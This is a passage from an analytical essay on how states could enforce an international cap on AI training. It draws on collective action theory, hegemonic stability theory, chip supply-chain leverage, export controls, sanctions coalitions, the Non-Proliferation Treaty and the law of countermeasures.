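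The exit looks like a failure of internal stability, since the country now sells at the world price without a quota. But the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began in late February, makes this hard to judge. The war has cut supplies and pushed oil above $117 a barrel, according to The National's *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (2026). With prices that high, one member's departure probably had little effect on them, and in the cartel model a member has no reason to stay if leaving barely changes the price. One analyst quoted by MarineLink attributed the higher output mainly to the country's willingness to take risks to restart exports early, while another thought leaving OPEC had clearly helped.

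The war also makes it difficult to assess the remaining members' discipline, which will be properly tested only when they can export more than their quotas allow. Most Gulf members of OPEC+ were still pumping well below their targets in early November, according to MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026), so they had little opportunity to cheat and would have struggled to punish the Emirates by flooding the market. Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that OPEC+ has postponed its decision on future quotas until June 2027.

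## Whether one large state or a few chip producers would punish alone

In the ten-state example, it takes three states to punish the violator because no single state gains enough to act alone. But suppose one state gains 40 from stopping the violator, while the other nine still gain 10 each. That state can contribute the full 28 itself and come out 12 ahead, so it doesn't need a coalition or a promise from anyone. The other nine contribute nothing.

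Olson calls a group privileged if one member's own gain exceeds the whole cost. Both amounts can also be compared as shares of the group's total gain. Here the ten states together gain 130. The large state gets 31 percent of that and the cost equals 22 percent of it, so the large state would rather bear the whole cost than leave the violation unpunished.

By punishing alone, the large state nets 12, only slightly more than the 10 each abstainer gets. If its gain were 35, it would net only 7, less than the states it protects. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. The large state could threaten to do nothing unless the others contributed, but the threat isn't credible because the others know that the large state would lose 12 by carrying it out.

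The large state will also do less than the group would like. Suppose that after the training run ends, searching for copies of the model would cost 12. The search is worth 10 to the large state and 2.5 to each of the others, or 32.5 in all. The large state won't spend 12 to gain 10, so nobody searches.

Adding a second large state can make punishment less likely. Suppose each state gains 40 if either one punishes the violator, but the one that does so gives up 28 of that gain. Each would punish if it were sure the other would not. This is a volunteer's dilemma, and Diekmann's formula gives a 49 percent chance that both wait. Olson doubted that a privileged group would keep making this mistake for long, but a training run may finish within a few months, before either state acts.

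Even if no state gains enough to act alone, a few may gain enough to act together. The political theorist Russell Hardin used *k* for the size of the smallest subgroup that would benefit from acting even if no one else contributed. With ten equal states *k* is three, and in a privileged group it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that this subgroup also faces a collective action problem, and that its members would harm themselves if they refused to act in order to punish the free riders.

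### Hegemonic stability theory

In the 1970s, scholars of international relations applied Olson's argument about large members to world order. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that a stable world economy is a public good and needs "one stabilizer", a state large enough to keep its market open in a recession and to lend in a crisis. In Kindleberger's account, no state did this in the 1930s because Britain no longer could and the United States would not. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, described the resulting "theory of hegemonic stability" as the view that international rules and institutions develop more easily when one state dominates.

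Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner all thought that the United States was losing its dominance by the mid-1970s and that the open world economy would suffer, as the theory predicted. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, found that American output had fallen from 58 percent of the total for the OECD, a club of rich countries, in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970. But trade kept growing faster than the world economy, and the system did not collapse. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because the American share then stopped falling and was still about 40 percent in 1986. The United States remained by far the largest economy, so the loss of dominance that the theory was about had not happened.

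Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, challenged the reasoning instead. The theory assumes that openness is a public good and that states cannot act collectively without a dominant power. Snidal doubted especially the second assumption, and used simple models to show that a dominant power's decline can leave the group better off, with the benefits shared more fairly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, considered his argument for this conclusion ill-founded but reached a similar one with their own model.

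The ten-state example shows how decline might spread the burden. If the large state's gain falls from 40 to 20, it needs a partner. If the two split the burden in proportion to their gains, the large state bears 18.67 and its partner 9.33, and each gains slightly more than it bears. But as in the cartel models, the large state might wait for smaller states to act without it. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, found the same difficulty in their model of joint leadership. Several sets of leaders can be stable, and the leaders disagree about which of them should bear the burden.

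Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, called hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited" but still thought that the distribution of power mattered. In their model, states contribute repeatedly to a public good, and the largest state decides how much to demand of the others. A very large leader gathers a narrower coalition than a smaller leader would, but its members contribute much more. An AI treaty might do better with a narrow coalition, since a few states that stopped selling chips would hurt a violator more than a hundred that recalled their ambassadors.

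### A useful but self-serving enforcer

Verdier, in *Transnational Enforcement Leadership and the World Police Paradox*, applies this line of thought directly to enforcement, mostly against criminals and companies that operate across borders. In Verdier's example, a gang of hackers does $10 of harm to each of 20 countries, and breaking it up would cost $40. No ordinary country will pay that, but one with a quarter of the world's economy might suffer a quarter of the total harm, or $50, and act for its own sake. (The United States produced about 24 percent of world output in 2021.)

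A state that leads enforcement can also gain benefits that it doesn't have to share. The United States has collected more than $17 billion in penalties from global banks, many of them foreign. Enforcers can shape the law, too. The European Union brought trade complaints about Korean milk powder and Argentine shoes, though little money was at stake, and won rulings that it later used against the American steel tariffs.

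Verdier's best example of leadership is the fight against tax evasion. For years Switzerland would not share information about foreign account holders, and Austria and Luxembourg also refused because they feared losing customers to Switzerland. American prosecutors then threatened UBS, the largest Swiss bank, which paid $780 million and handed over 4,450 names. Congress added a heavy tax on foreign banks that did not report their American customers. Once Switzerland had given in to the United States, it had no good excuse for refusing its neighbors, and more than 120 jurisdictions now belong to a common reporting system. The United States is not one of them, and critics say some American states have become havens for illicit money.

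Verdier calls this the "World Police Paradox". A leader's enforcement usually leaves the world better off, but the leader chooses which rules to enforce and may exempt itself. Verdier accepts this as second best, because the likely alternative is little or no enforcement, and because a leader that goes too far will lose the help it needs from other states. That seems reasonable for bank secrecy, but it would work less well for a cap on AI training, because a leader that policed its rivals and exempted its own laboratories would leave much of the danger in place.

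The argument also applies less well to governments than to banks. The United States could fine UBS because UBS needed access to American markets and had nothing comparable to withhold. Verdier believes that powerful states can also lead in punishing other states, since they have large markets and control financial networks, but acknowledges that they seldom recover money from a state they punish. The punishing state would need some other source of strength, and in AI the obvious candidate is chips.

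### Who controls the chips

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has proposed an international halt to superintelligence development, describes the AI chip supply chain as extremely narrow. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a few plants. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a market that three companies dominate.

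| Stage | Main suppliers | Home states | Likely effect of a refusal on a state that buys finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | United States | New deliveries stop almost at once |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | New deliveries stop once stocks run out |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Little for years, because existing plants keep their machines |
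| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | New deliveries stop once stocks run out, if all three companies refuse |

This differs from what economists call a summation good, such as cutting emissions, where each country's cuts add to everyone else's. Chip production needs every stage, so a complete refusal at one stage can halt it even if the others are willing. Denial is therefore closer to a best-shot good, where the largest single effort decides the outcome. Taiwan could cut off a violator alone, without waiting for two partners as a state in the ten-state example must.

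Suppliers at the same stage, however, can replace one another. If SK Hynix and Micron refuse to sell memory for the violator's chips and Samsung has capacity to spare, the violator gets its memory. At that stage the least willing supplier decides the outcome, which is a weakest-link good. Both features fit in one formula. If *w*(*i*, *s*) is the share of its usual supply that company *i* at stage *s* withholds, and any company could serve the whole market at its stage, then

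denial = max over *s* of [ min over *i* of *w*(*i*, *s*) ].

Denial is 100 percent if all three memory makers withhold everything, but it is zero if even one of them withholds nothing and nobody at the other stages withholds anything.

A supplier can gain more by selling to the violator while others refuse than by joining them. Suppose three states each host a memory-chip maker, each state earns 9 from sales meant for the violator, and stopping the violator is worth 10 to each. If all three refuse to sell, each comes out 1 ahead. But if two refuse and the third takes over their sales, the third comes out 18 ahead and the violation continues. In an assurance game, a firm commitment by the other two to refuse would lead the third to refuse as well, but here it gives the third more reason to sell, because it can take the whole market.

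The formula also overstates the power of states early in the chain. ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines to TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan. If the Netherlands refuses to sell machines to the violator but Taiwan keeps selling it chips, the violator can still get them, because TSMC already has its machines. To cut off that supply, the Dutch would have to stop supplying and servicing TSMC until it stopped selling to the violator, which would hurt every other buyer of chips too. So a state early in the chain can block one customer only if the states after it apply the same restriction. The United States tries to make them do this by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology.

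One gap in the supply chain can let through a large number of chips. American rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had made chips of that design for another Chinese company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them.

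Cutting off supplies does not affect chips that a violator has already installed, unless their makers built in a way to switch them off. The MIRI team points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a cut-off state would gradually fall behind. An embargo would therefore set back the violator's next few models, but a training run already under way could still finish.

### What export controls have shown so far

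The United States has used the chip supply chain against China, though not to punish a breach of an AI treaty, since no such treaty exists. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China before its allies had agreed to do the same. Japan's controls on equipment took effect in July 2023 and new Dutch ones that September. The Netherlands had already withheld ASML's most advanced machines since 2019, under American pressure. Chinese factories stocked up on equipment before the Japanese and new Dutch controls took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, according to the company's annual results.

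This case resembles a privileged group, and the narrow, demanding coalition in the model by Stone and colleagues, in that one state acted alone and the two whose companies could most easily have taken over its sales followed within a year. But the Dutch and Japanese governments were not simply volunteering, because they had to reckon with American claims over equipment that contained American technology. The United States also had a private reason to accept losses, since it was trying to stay ahead of a rival. Webb and Krasner distinguish a version of hegemonic stability theory about public goods from one in which states care about their relative position, and the second describes this case better. A state that accepts losses to hold back a competitor may not accept them to defend a cap that also binds its own companies.

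The losses were large enough to matter politically. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. By July the administration had promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25 percent going to the government.

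These deals reverse the incentive that Verdier describes. A government that fines a bank makes money by punishing, but one that has come to count on a share of chip sales would have to give up that money to impose an embargo.

China also found that it could retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and in October 2025 it announced broad controls on their export. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. In terms of Thompson's game, China had raised *m*, the enforcer's loss from imposing sanctions, until the United States preferred to give way on that rule.

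American policy has since tightened on remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centers abroad without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is a heavy penalty for a company in a race, but Moonshot would still be training new models. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's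 *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The policy has loosened and tightened several times in two years under one president. A government thinking of breaking a treaty might reasonably expect to bargain its way out of an embargo or wait for the policy to loosen again.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and linking them into one large cluster would be hard to hide. Even so, the middle estimate is large enough that a determined government might not need legal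 imports for one forbidden training run.

### When the violator is part of the supply chain

The most serious weakness in this plan is that the states best able to withhold chips include those most likely to break the treaty. The United States and China have the strongest AI companies, so they have the most to gain from training a model above the cap. The MIRI team thinks a coalition of the two and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the most advanced AI hardware. They may well be right, but this would mainly prevent violations by states outside the coalition, which have few chips and little prospect of overtaking either country.

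If the United States broke the cap, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop it from getting new chips. But they would be punishing a country that helps to defend them, buys much of what they make and supplies technology their factories need. In the ten-state example, the violator would be the state that gains 40. If the nine remaining enforcers gain 10 each, at least three would still have to act. If American retaliation doubled the loss from punishing to 56, at least six would have to. Taiwan's leverage over the United States is also weakening, because TSMC began making Nvidia's most advanced chips in Arizona in 2025.

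A threat to withhold chips works only on a state that still receives them, and the United States already withholds its best chips from China. American officials have defended chip sales to China partly by arguing that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence would make China easier to threaten, but creating it requires selling a rival the chips it would need to break the treaty. Beijing seems to have noticed the risk of dependence, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the Nvidia chips on offer.

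China is also replacing them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. These chips are less capable than Nvidia's, and China still lacks extreme ultraviolet machines. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, and the MIRI team describes China's progress in copying the supply chain as slow. But a violator doesn't need the best chips if it can get enough slightly worse ones. The more often other states restrict chip supplies to put pressure on it, the more reason it has to make its own chips.

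Each new factory outside the coalition makes cutting off supplies less likely to stop the violator, so even a state with a great deal at stake may lose its reason to act alone. The state that gains 40 from stopping the violator will accept a loss of 28 only if it thinks the cutoff is at least 70 percent likely to work.

Better training methods have the same effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, probably fewer than smugglers brought into China in 2024.

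## How states have shared the cost of sanctions

When no state can stop a violator alone, several have to share the burden of punishing it. Past attempts to do this are harder to interpret than laboratory experiments, because outsiders rarely know how much each government wanted the rule enforced. Trade disputes are a good first case because a country that loses exports to a rival's policy almost certainly wants that policy to end.

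### Violations that harm many countries

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no prosecutor, so members have to bring complaints themselves, and any concession a member wins must go to every other member too. When the United States blocked Canadian trucks carrying cattle and pigs in 1998, Canada complained within 15 days. American corn subsidies lowered prices for growers everywhere, but no member challenged them for more than 11 years, until Canada did.

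Johns and Pelc (2017), in *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO*, explain the difference with a model in which a policy harms *n* countries. In each period, every government privately learns how much pressure it faces at home to respond, and all decide simultaneously whether to file a complaint. They hold the total harm fixed and divide it equally, so as *n* grows, each country has less at stake and is less likely to file. If filing is expensive enough, the chance that any country files also falls.

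The study tested this on 360 disputes from 1995 to 2013. Policies that affected every member had been in force for an average of 1,034 days when somebody complained, compared with 779 days for policies that affected only some members. In the study's simplest statistical model, the rate of challenge was 39 percent lower for policies that affected every member. A country also tended to complain sooner when it had more trade at stake, and later when the rest of the world had more at stake.

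Complainants won nearly all their claims in 58 percent of the cases against policies that affected everyone, compared with 32 percent of other cases. Johns and Pelc argue that a government tempted to leave a case to others will file only if the case is unusually strong. The gap in success rates is weaker evidence of free riding than the delays are, because a law that applies to all foreign goods may be easier to prove unlawful than a duty on one exporter. The data also leave out violations that nobody has challenged, where free riding may be most complete.

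More than 90 percent of the disputes affected several countries, but fewer than 10 percent had several complainants. Legal fees can't fully explain this, because they usually run to only a few million dollars. The policies that reached arbitration over damages did an average of $622 million of harm a year, though those cases were unusually stubborn. Political consequences probably matter more. Japan's foreign ministry regularly stops its trade ministry from filing complaints against China, and African cotton producers would not join a case against the United States even as third parties, because they feared losing aid.

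In 1994 the United States asked the European Union for help in negotiating rules on intellectual property with China. The EU had no objection to the aim but refused, fairly plainly because it preferred to leave the work to the United States. When the Americans reached a deal the next year, European negotiators hurried to China to make sure that their own companies would get the same protection.

These results may not carry over directly to an AI treaty. Johns and Pelc divided a fixed harm among more and more countries, but an illegal training run could endanger each state just as much no matter how many others it endangered. When Johns and Pelc instead kept each country's stake constant and added countries, each was still less likely to file, but the chance that at least one would file rose. In the volunteer's dilemma, that chance falls as the group grows. It probably rose here because a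 larger group is more likely to include a government under heavy pressure to act.

Who the violator is may matter more. Complaints against Japan came after 507 days on average, those against the EU after 826 and those against the United States after 1,079. Countries may hesitate to challenge the United States, although these averages do not adjust for the kinds of policy each defendant adopted.

A central prosecutor can bring cases that nobody else has much reason to bring. Environmental rules, whose benefits are widely spread, were the subject of 7.5 percent of the lawsuits the European Commission brought against member states between 1954 and 2009, but only 1.8 percent of those brought by individuals and firms.

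### Leaders, followers and deserters

Economic sanctions often need several participants, whereas one country can file a trade complaint alone. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Martin studied 99 cases of sanctions since 1945. One state usually takes the lead, and the others are tempted to free ride on its efforts. Martin explained in a later article that the leader makes threats or offers payments on unrelated matters to win them over. Martin found that sanctions were most credible when an international institution was involved and the leader was willing to bear heavy costs itself.

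Martin's second finding suggests that many reluctant states were not simply waiting for another state to bear the cost. States that were waiting, like the abstainers in the ten-state example, should be pleased to see a leader accept heavy losses and do nothing themselves. The leader's sacrifice would, however, reassure a state that was willing to join but afraid of being left exposed, as in the assurance game. It might also convince waverers that the leader would carry out its threats against them.

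Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, was less hopeful about coalitions. Earlier statistical work had found that sanctions with more international support were no more successful than others, and sometimes less so. Drezner examined 110 cases to find out why. The state leading the sanctions had no help in 61 of them and significant help in only ten.

Drezner found that the success of joint sanctions depended on whether an international organization backed them. When one did, wider cooperation went with larger concessions from the target, but coalitions without that backing did worse than a single state acting alone. He found little support for the idea that coalitions do worse because leaders seek partners mainly in the hardest disputes, where the target is least likely to give way, or because a coalition has to unite around a principle, which leaves it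 no room to compromise.

Smuggling does not explain this, because the sanctions still hurt their targets. Among cases without an international organization's backing, the target lost about 1 percent of its national income when the state leading the sanctions had no help and 3.3 percent when it had significant help. Drezner concluded that targets endured the greater loss because they expected the coalition to break up.

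The American grain embargo on the Soviet Union fell apart. President Carter announced it in January 1980 in response to the invasion of Afghanistan, and eight days later the other main exporters promised not to take advantage of it. None of them supported the invasion, and all thought they would be better off if the Soviet Union suffered for it. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina abandoned the embargo within days and signed a five-year deal in April. Australia and then Canada sold more grain too, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981. This is close to a pure case of second-order free riding, because the countries that abandoned the embargo wanted the Soviet Union punished but sold it grain for the money.

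An organization could threaten to punish members that desert, but Drezner doubted that such threats are credible. He argued that organizations help by reassuring each member that the others are staying and by giving leaders an excuse to resist exporters at home. They can also arrange compensation, as they did for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq.

Only 24 of Drezner's cases had an organization's backing, and organizations may prefer to back sanctions that their members already care about. Later evidence also contradicts his pessimism about coalitions in general. The political scientists Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a data set several times larger and found in 2009 that joint sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. In an expanded version of those data, which covers threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005, joint efforts succeeded in 56 percent of cases and unilateral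 ones in 35 percent. Bapat and Morgan's results suggest that an organization matters most when a coalition makes several demands at once. A coalition that demanded only an end to one training run might need less formal backing than Drezner's results imply.

The expanded data also show that states leading sanctions were more likely to have partners if they had shown strong commitment to their past sanctions. Long membership in the organization coordinating the sanctions largely made up for a weak record, but it made little difference for other leaders. These findings fit only loosely with the theory that repeated dealings support cooperation. The data record whether a leader had partners, but not which other states stayed out or why.

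The political scientists Bryan Early and Robert Spice argued that small organizations such as the EU should be much better than the United Nations at getting their members to cooperate. Early explained the argument in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (Cato Unbound, 2014).

Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) separates countries that help a sanctioned state for political reasons, as the Soviet Union helped Cuba, from those that do it for profit. The United Arab Emirates, a partner of the United States, became a hub for trade with Iran during American sanctions. Such a country not only abstains from enforcement but also takes over trade that the enforcers have given up. In the ten-state example, an abstainer that picked up 7 points of the enforcers' lost trade would get 17 instead of 10, provided the violator still stopped. It would trade enough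 to let the violator continue only if doing so brought in more than 10 points of additional trade.

### The coalition against Russia

The sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 hurt some of the countries that imposed them much more than others. *Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) used a model of world trade to estimate each country's losses from these sanctions and from those imposed on Iran in 2012. It estimated that the sanctions on Russia reduced Russia's economic welfare (roughly, what its people could afford to consume) by 1.44 percent, while the average member of the coalition lost 0.12 percent. Lithuania, Estonia, Ukraine, Latvia and Georgia lost the most relative to their size.

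Russia's small neighbors bore the heaviest relative burden, whereas Olson expected small members to exploit large ones. These neighbors also had the most to fear from Russia, so they may have had more reason than most to accept that burden. To equalize percentage losses, the members would have had to pay $4.9 billion into a common fund. The United States would have contributed $2.7 billion, and Lithuania would have received 0.65 percent of its GDP. Such a fund would give exposed members less reason to leave, but the United States would have to pay for losses that its partners now bear.

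A country's losses from imposing sanctions can fall or rise as others join. A typical member of the coalition against Russia would have lost 0.125 percent by acting alone, but lost 0.120 percent as the last to join. Russian exporters had fewer customers left and had to cut their prices, which reduced the losses of countries still buying some of their goods. Under the sanctions on Iran, the loss rose from 0.020 to 0.023 percent because the members had all stopped buying Iranian oil and were bidding against one another for replacements.

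China was the most important country outside both coalitions. Chowdhry and colleagues estimated what would have changed if it had joined.

| Change in economic welfare | Russia, 2014 sanctions | Iran, 2012 sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Target, with China outside | −1.44% | −1.90% |
| Target, with China inside | −1.76% | −3.33% |
| China, if it stays outside | +0.005% | +0.003% |
| China, if it joins | −0.024% | −0.030% |
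| Average member, with China outside | −0.120% | −0.022% |
| Average member, with China inside | −0.117% | −0.023% |

If these figures are right, cost can hardly explain why China stayed out of the sanctions on Russia, because joining would have left it only about 0.03 percent worse off than staying out. A free rider put off by so small a loss must have cared very little about punishing Russia, and China more likely opposed the punishment. The estimate is open to dispute, however, as Chowdhry and colleagues cite another model in which China's participation would do Russia little extra harm and be much more expensive for China and the coalition.

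The sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were far broader. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the invasion, but only around 40 imposed sanctions. Votes are weak evidence of what governments want, but they help distinguish among the states that did not impose sanctions. China and India abstained, while Turkey, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates voted to condemn Russia and then kept trading with it.

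Of these, Turkey looks most like a second-order free rider. Turkish companies sold Ukraine armed drones, and the government closed the Black Sea straits to Russian and other warships. Meanwhile, Turkish exports to Russia grew from under $6 billion in 2021 to almost $11 billion in 2023. Turkey maintains that it follows only sanctions approved by the United Nations. If so, it would stay out even if joining cost it nothing, and its abstention reflects a disagreement about who may authorize sanctions. But Turkey also profits from staying out, so it is hard to tell whether it abstains on principle or to protect its trade.

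After the United States threatened in December 2023 to penalize foreign banks that financed Russia's war industry, some banks in Turkey and China turned Russian customers away. Those banks, at least, seem to have been serving Russian customers for profit.

Russia supplied about 2 percent of India's imported oil before the war and more than a third in 2023. The coalition partly wanted this increase, although India seemed to be profiting from other countries' sanctions. The coalition's price cap, which took effect in December 2022, was meant to keep Russian oil on the market while reducing Russia's earnings from it. A complete embargo would have made buyers compete for replacement oil, as the embargo on Iran did, but on a much larger scale. India did not share the coalition's wish to punish Russia, but its purchases of cheap Russian oil helped hold down the price that the enforcers paid for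 oil from other suppliers.

Much other trade took a new route. China's trade with Russia rose from $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023. European exports to Kyrgyzstan and Armenia jumped after the invasion, and some of the goods evidently went on to Russia. European exporters and their customers arrange this evasion themselves, so it can happen even if every government in the coalition remains committed.

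Some disputes inside the coalition were about the aim of the sanctions, and others were about who should bear the burden. Hungary's government openly opposed many of the sanctions but remained in the coalition because Hungary belonged to the EU. It obtained an exemption for oil delivered by pipeline and repeatedly delayed renewals. Belgium supported freezing Russian assets, most of which were held at a financial institution in Brussels. In 2025 other EU members wanted to use these assets, the coalition's best tool for punishing Russia, to back a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium would have borne most of the legal and financial risk and refused to agree without firm guarantees from the others. That December, EU leaders decided to borrow the money jointly instead.

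Refusing Russian oil has probably become harder since then, because the war with Iran has raised the price of the alternatives for coalition members and countries that were thinking of joining.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no penalties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, but it sets no punishment for a member that breaks this rule. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, finds this striking because the temptation to cheat is strong and the danger enormous. International agreements on coffee, by comparison, specify their penalties in great detail.

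In a random sample of 234 treaties, Koremenos found penalties in 46 percent of those on economics, 44 percent on human rights, 17 percent on security and 9 percent on the environment. Penalties were more common in treaties with more than two parties, and where states had a strong incentive to cheat or might struggle to keep their promises because of politics at home. A statistical model based on these features correctly classified about 85 percent of the sample.

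Koremenos thinks negotiators sometimes leave penalties out of a treaty on purpose, on the understanding that members may still punish a violator. She looked for examples among 14 treaties that lacked penalties even though the model gave them at least an even chance of having some. Their members differed more in how democratic they were, on two of the three measures she tried. She suggests that leaving penalties unwritten lets such a mixed group go easier on friendly governments. The evidence is thin because democracy scores were available for only eight or nine of the 14 treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an opening example but was not among the 14.

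The treaty's history fits the idea that members want discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The board did refer Iran in 2006. Iran's program was much larger and had been concealed for longer, so friendship with South Korea is not the only explanation for the difference. But a fixed penalty would have given the board less discretion to treat the two countries differently.

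The agency's power to refer a violator to the Security Council also weakens Koremenos's claim that the treaty has no substitute for penalties. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and on Iran, where they returned in 2025 after a long suspension. But any of its five permanent members can veto sanctions, so referral works only if none of them is determined to protect the violator. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea, which was open opposition rather than free riding.

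The penalties could equally be missing because negotiators disagreed about what they should be, or because each government wanted penalties but not an obligation to carry them out. Even when a treaty includes a penalty, governments can renegotiate it away. Koremenos expects economic penalties to survive renegotiation more often, because market incentives can make it worthwhile to impose them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not make any member responsible for punishing a violator. A government that stays out of sanctions therefore never has to explain whether it objects to the punishment or only to its cost, which makes free riding hard to identify.

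## What international law lets uninjured states do

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify how members may respond when one of them cheats, so general international law determines which responses are legal. Some of the most painful responses, such as freezing the violator's central bank reserves or grounding its airlines, would normally break promises the enforcing state has made. If only the direct victim may take such steps, other states that want to help must settle for milder ones or break the law too.

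### Countermeasures and their limits

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility, finished in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a body elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty. The Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002), but courts often rely on them.

The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion. Retorsion is unfriendly but breaks no obligation, so any state may use it against any other. A countermeasure would ordinarily be unlawful, and is lawful only because it responds to an earlier breach by the target. The same policy can be either retorsion or a countermeasure, depending on what the two states have promised each other.

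| Response to a violator | Promise it might break | Legal basis the enforcer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ending voluntary aid | None | None |
| Refusing to sell chips | WTO rules against export bans | The security exception in those rules, or the law of countermeasures |
| Grounding its airlines at once | An aviation agreement that requires notice | The law of countermeasures |
| Freezing its central bank's reserves | The immunity of state property, though lawyers disagree | Probably the law of countermeasures |

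Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must call on the violator to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. In an emergency it may act before giving notice, for example to freeze assets that the violator could move within hours. Its measures must not involve force and should be as reversible as possible. Article 51 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) also requires them to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The injured state must suspend them if the violation has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, so a violator cannot have them suspended by going to court while its training run continues.

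A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If there was no breach, the state taking them has itself broken the law. This could deter governments from acting on ambiguous evidence about what a data center's chips were computing.

The Commission also insisted that countermeasures are meant to induce a state to comply, not to punish it, so they must end once it has complied. This weakens them as a deterrent. In the earlier example, compliance was worth 10 to a state, a successful breakout 40 and a breach answered in time 4, so deterrence required an 83 percent chance of detection and response. If the others had to lift their measures as soon as the violator stopped, getting caught might leave it with 9 instead of 4, and the necessary chance would rise to 97 percent (30/31). However, enforcers may maintain countermeasures after the violation ends until the violator repairs the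 harm, which under a training cap might mean deleting the model.

An enforcer may aim countermeasures only at the violator, though they may incidentally hurt third states, for instance by disrupting trade that passes through the violator. A state that abstains from punishing has broken no obligation unless the treaty required it to help. An enforcer could therefore use countermeasures against abstainers only if the treaty contained the rule derived from Abreu's work, which makes failing to punish a breach.

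### Which states count as injured

Under Article 42, a state is injured if the violator broke an obligation owed to it individually. If the obligation was owed to a group, a member counts as injured if the breach affects it in particular. All the other members count as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all of them with regard to meeting the obligation themselves. The Commission's standard example of this is a disarmament treaty, because each party gives up weapons on condition that the others do.

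A cap on AI training could well belong in the same category. If so, an illegal training run would injure every party, and each could take countermeasures in its own right. This reading is most persuasive if governments accepted the cap to stop a race. It is less persuasive for a government that would hold back anyway because it feared any uncontrollable system, even its own, since another state's breach would not change that reason.

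Article 48 lets uninjured states hold a violator responsible in two cases. Any member of a group of states may do so if the breached obligation protects the group's collective interest (an obligation *erga omnes partes*, or owed to all parties). Any state may do so if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*). In both cases, uninjured states may demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the breach and compensate its victims.

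The articles do not settle whether uninjured states may back these demands with countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose to avoid taking a side.

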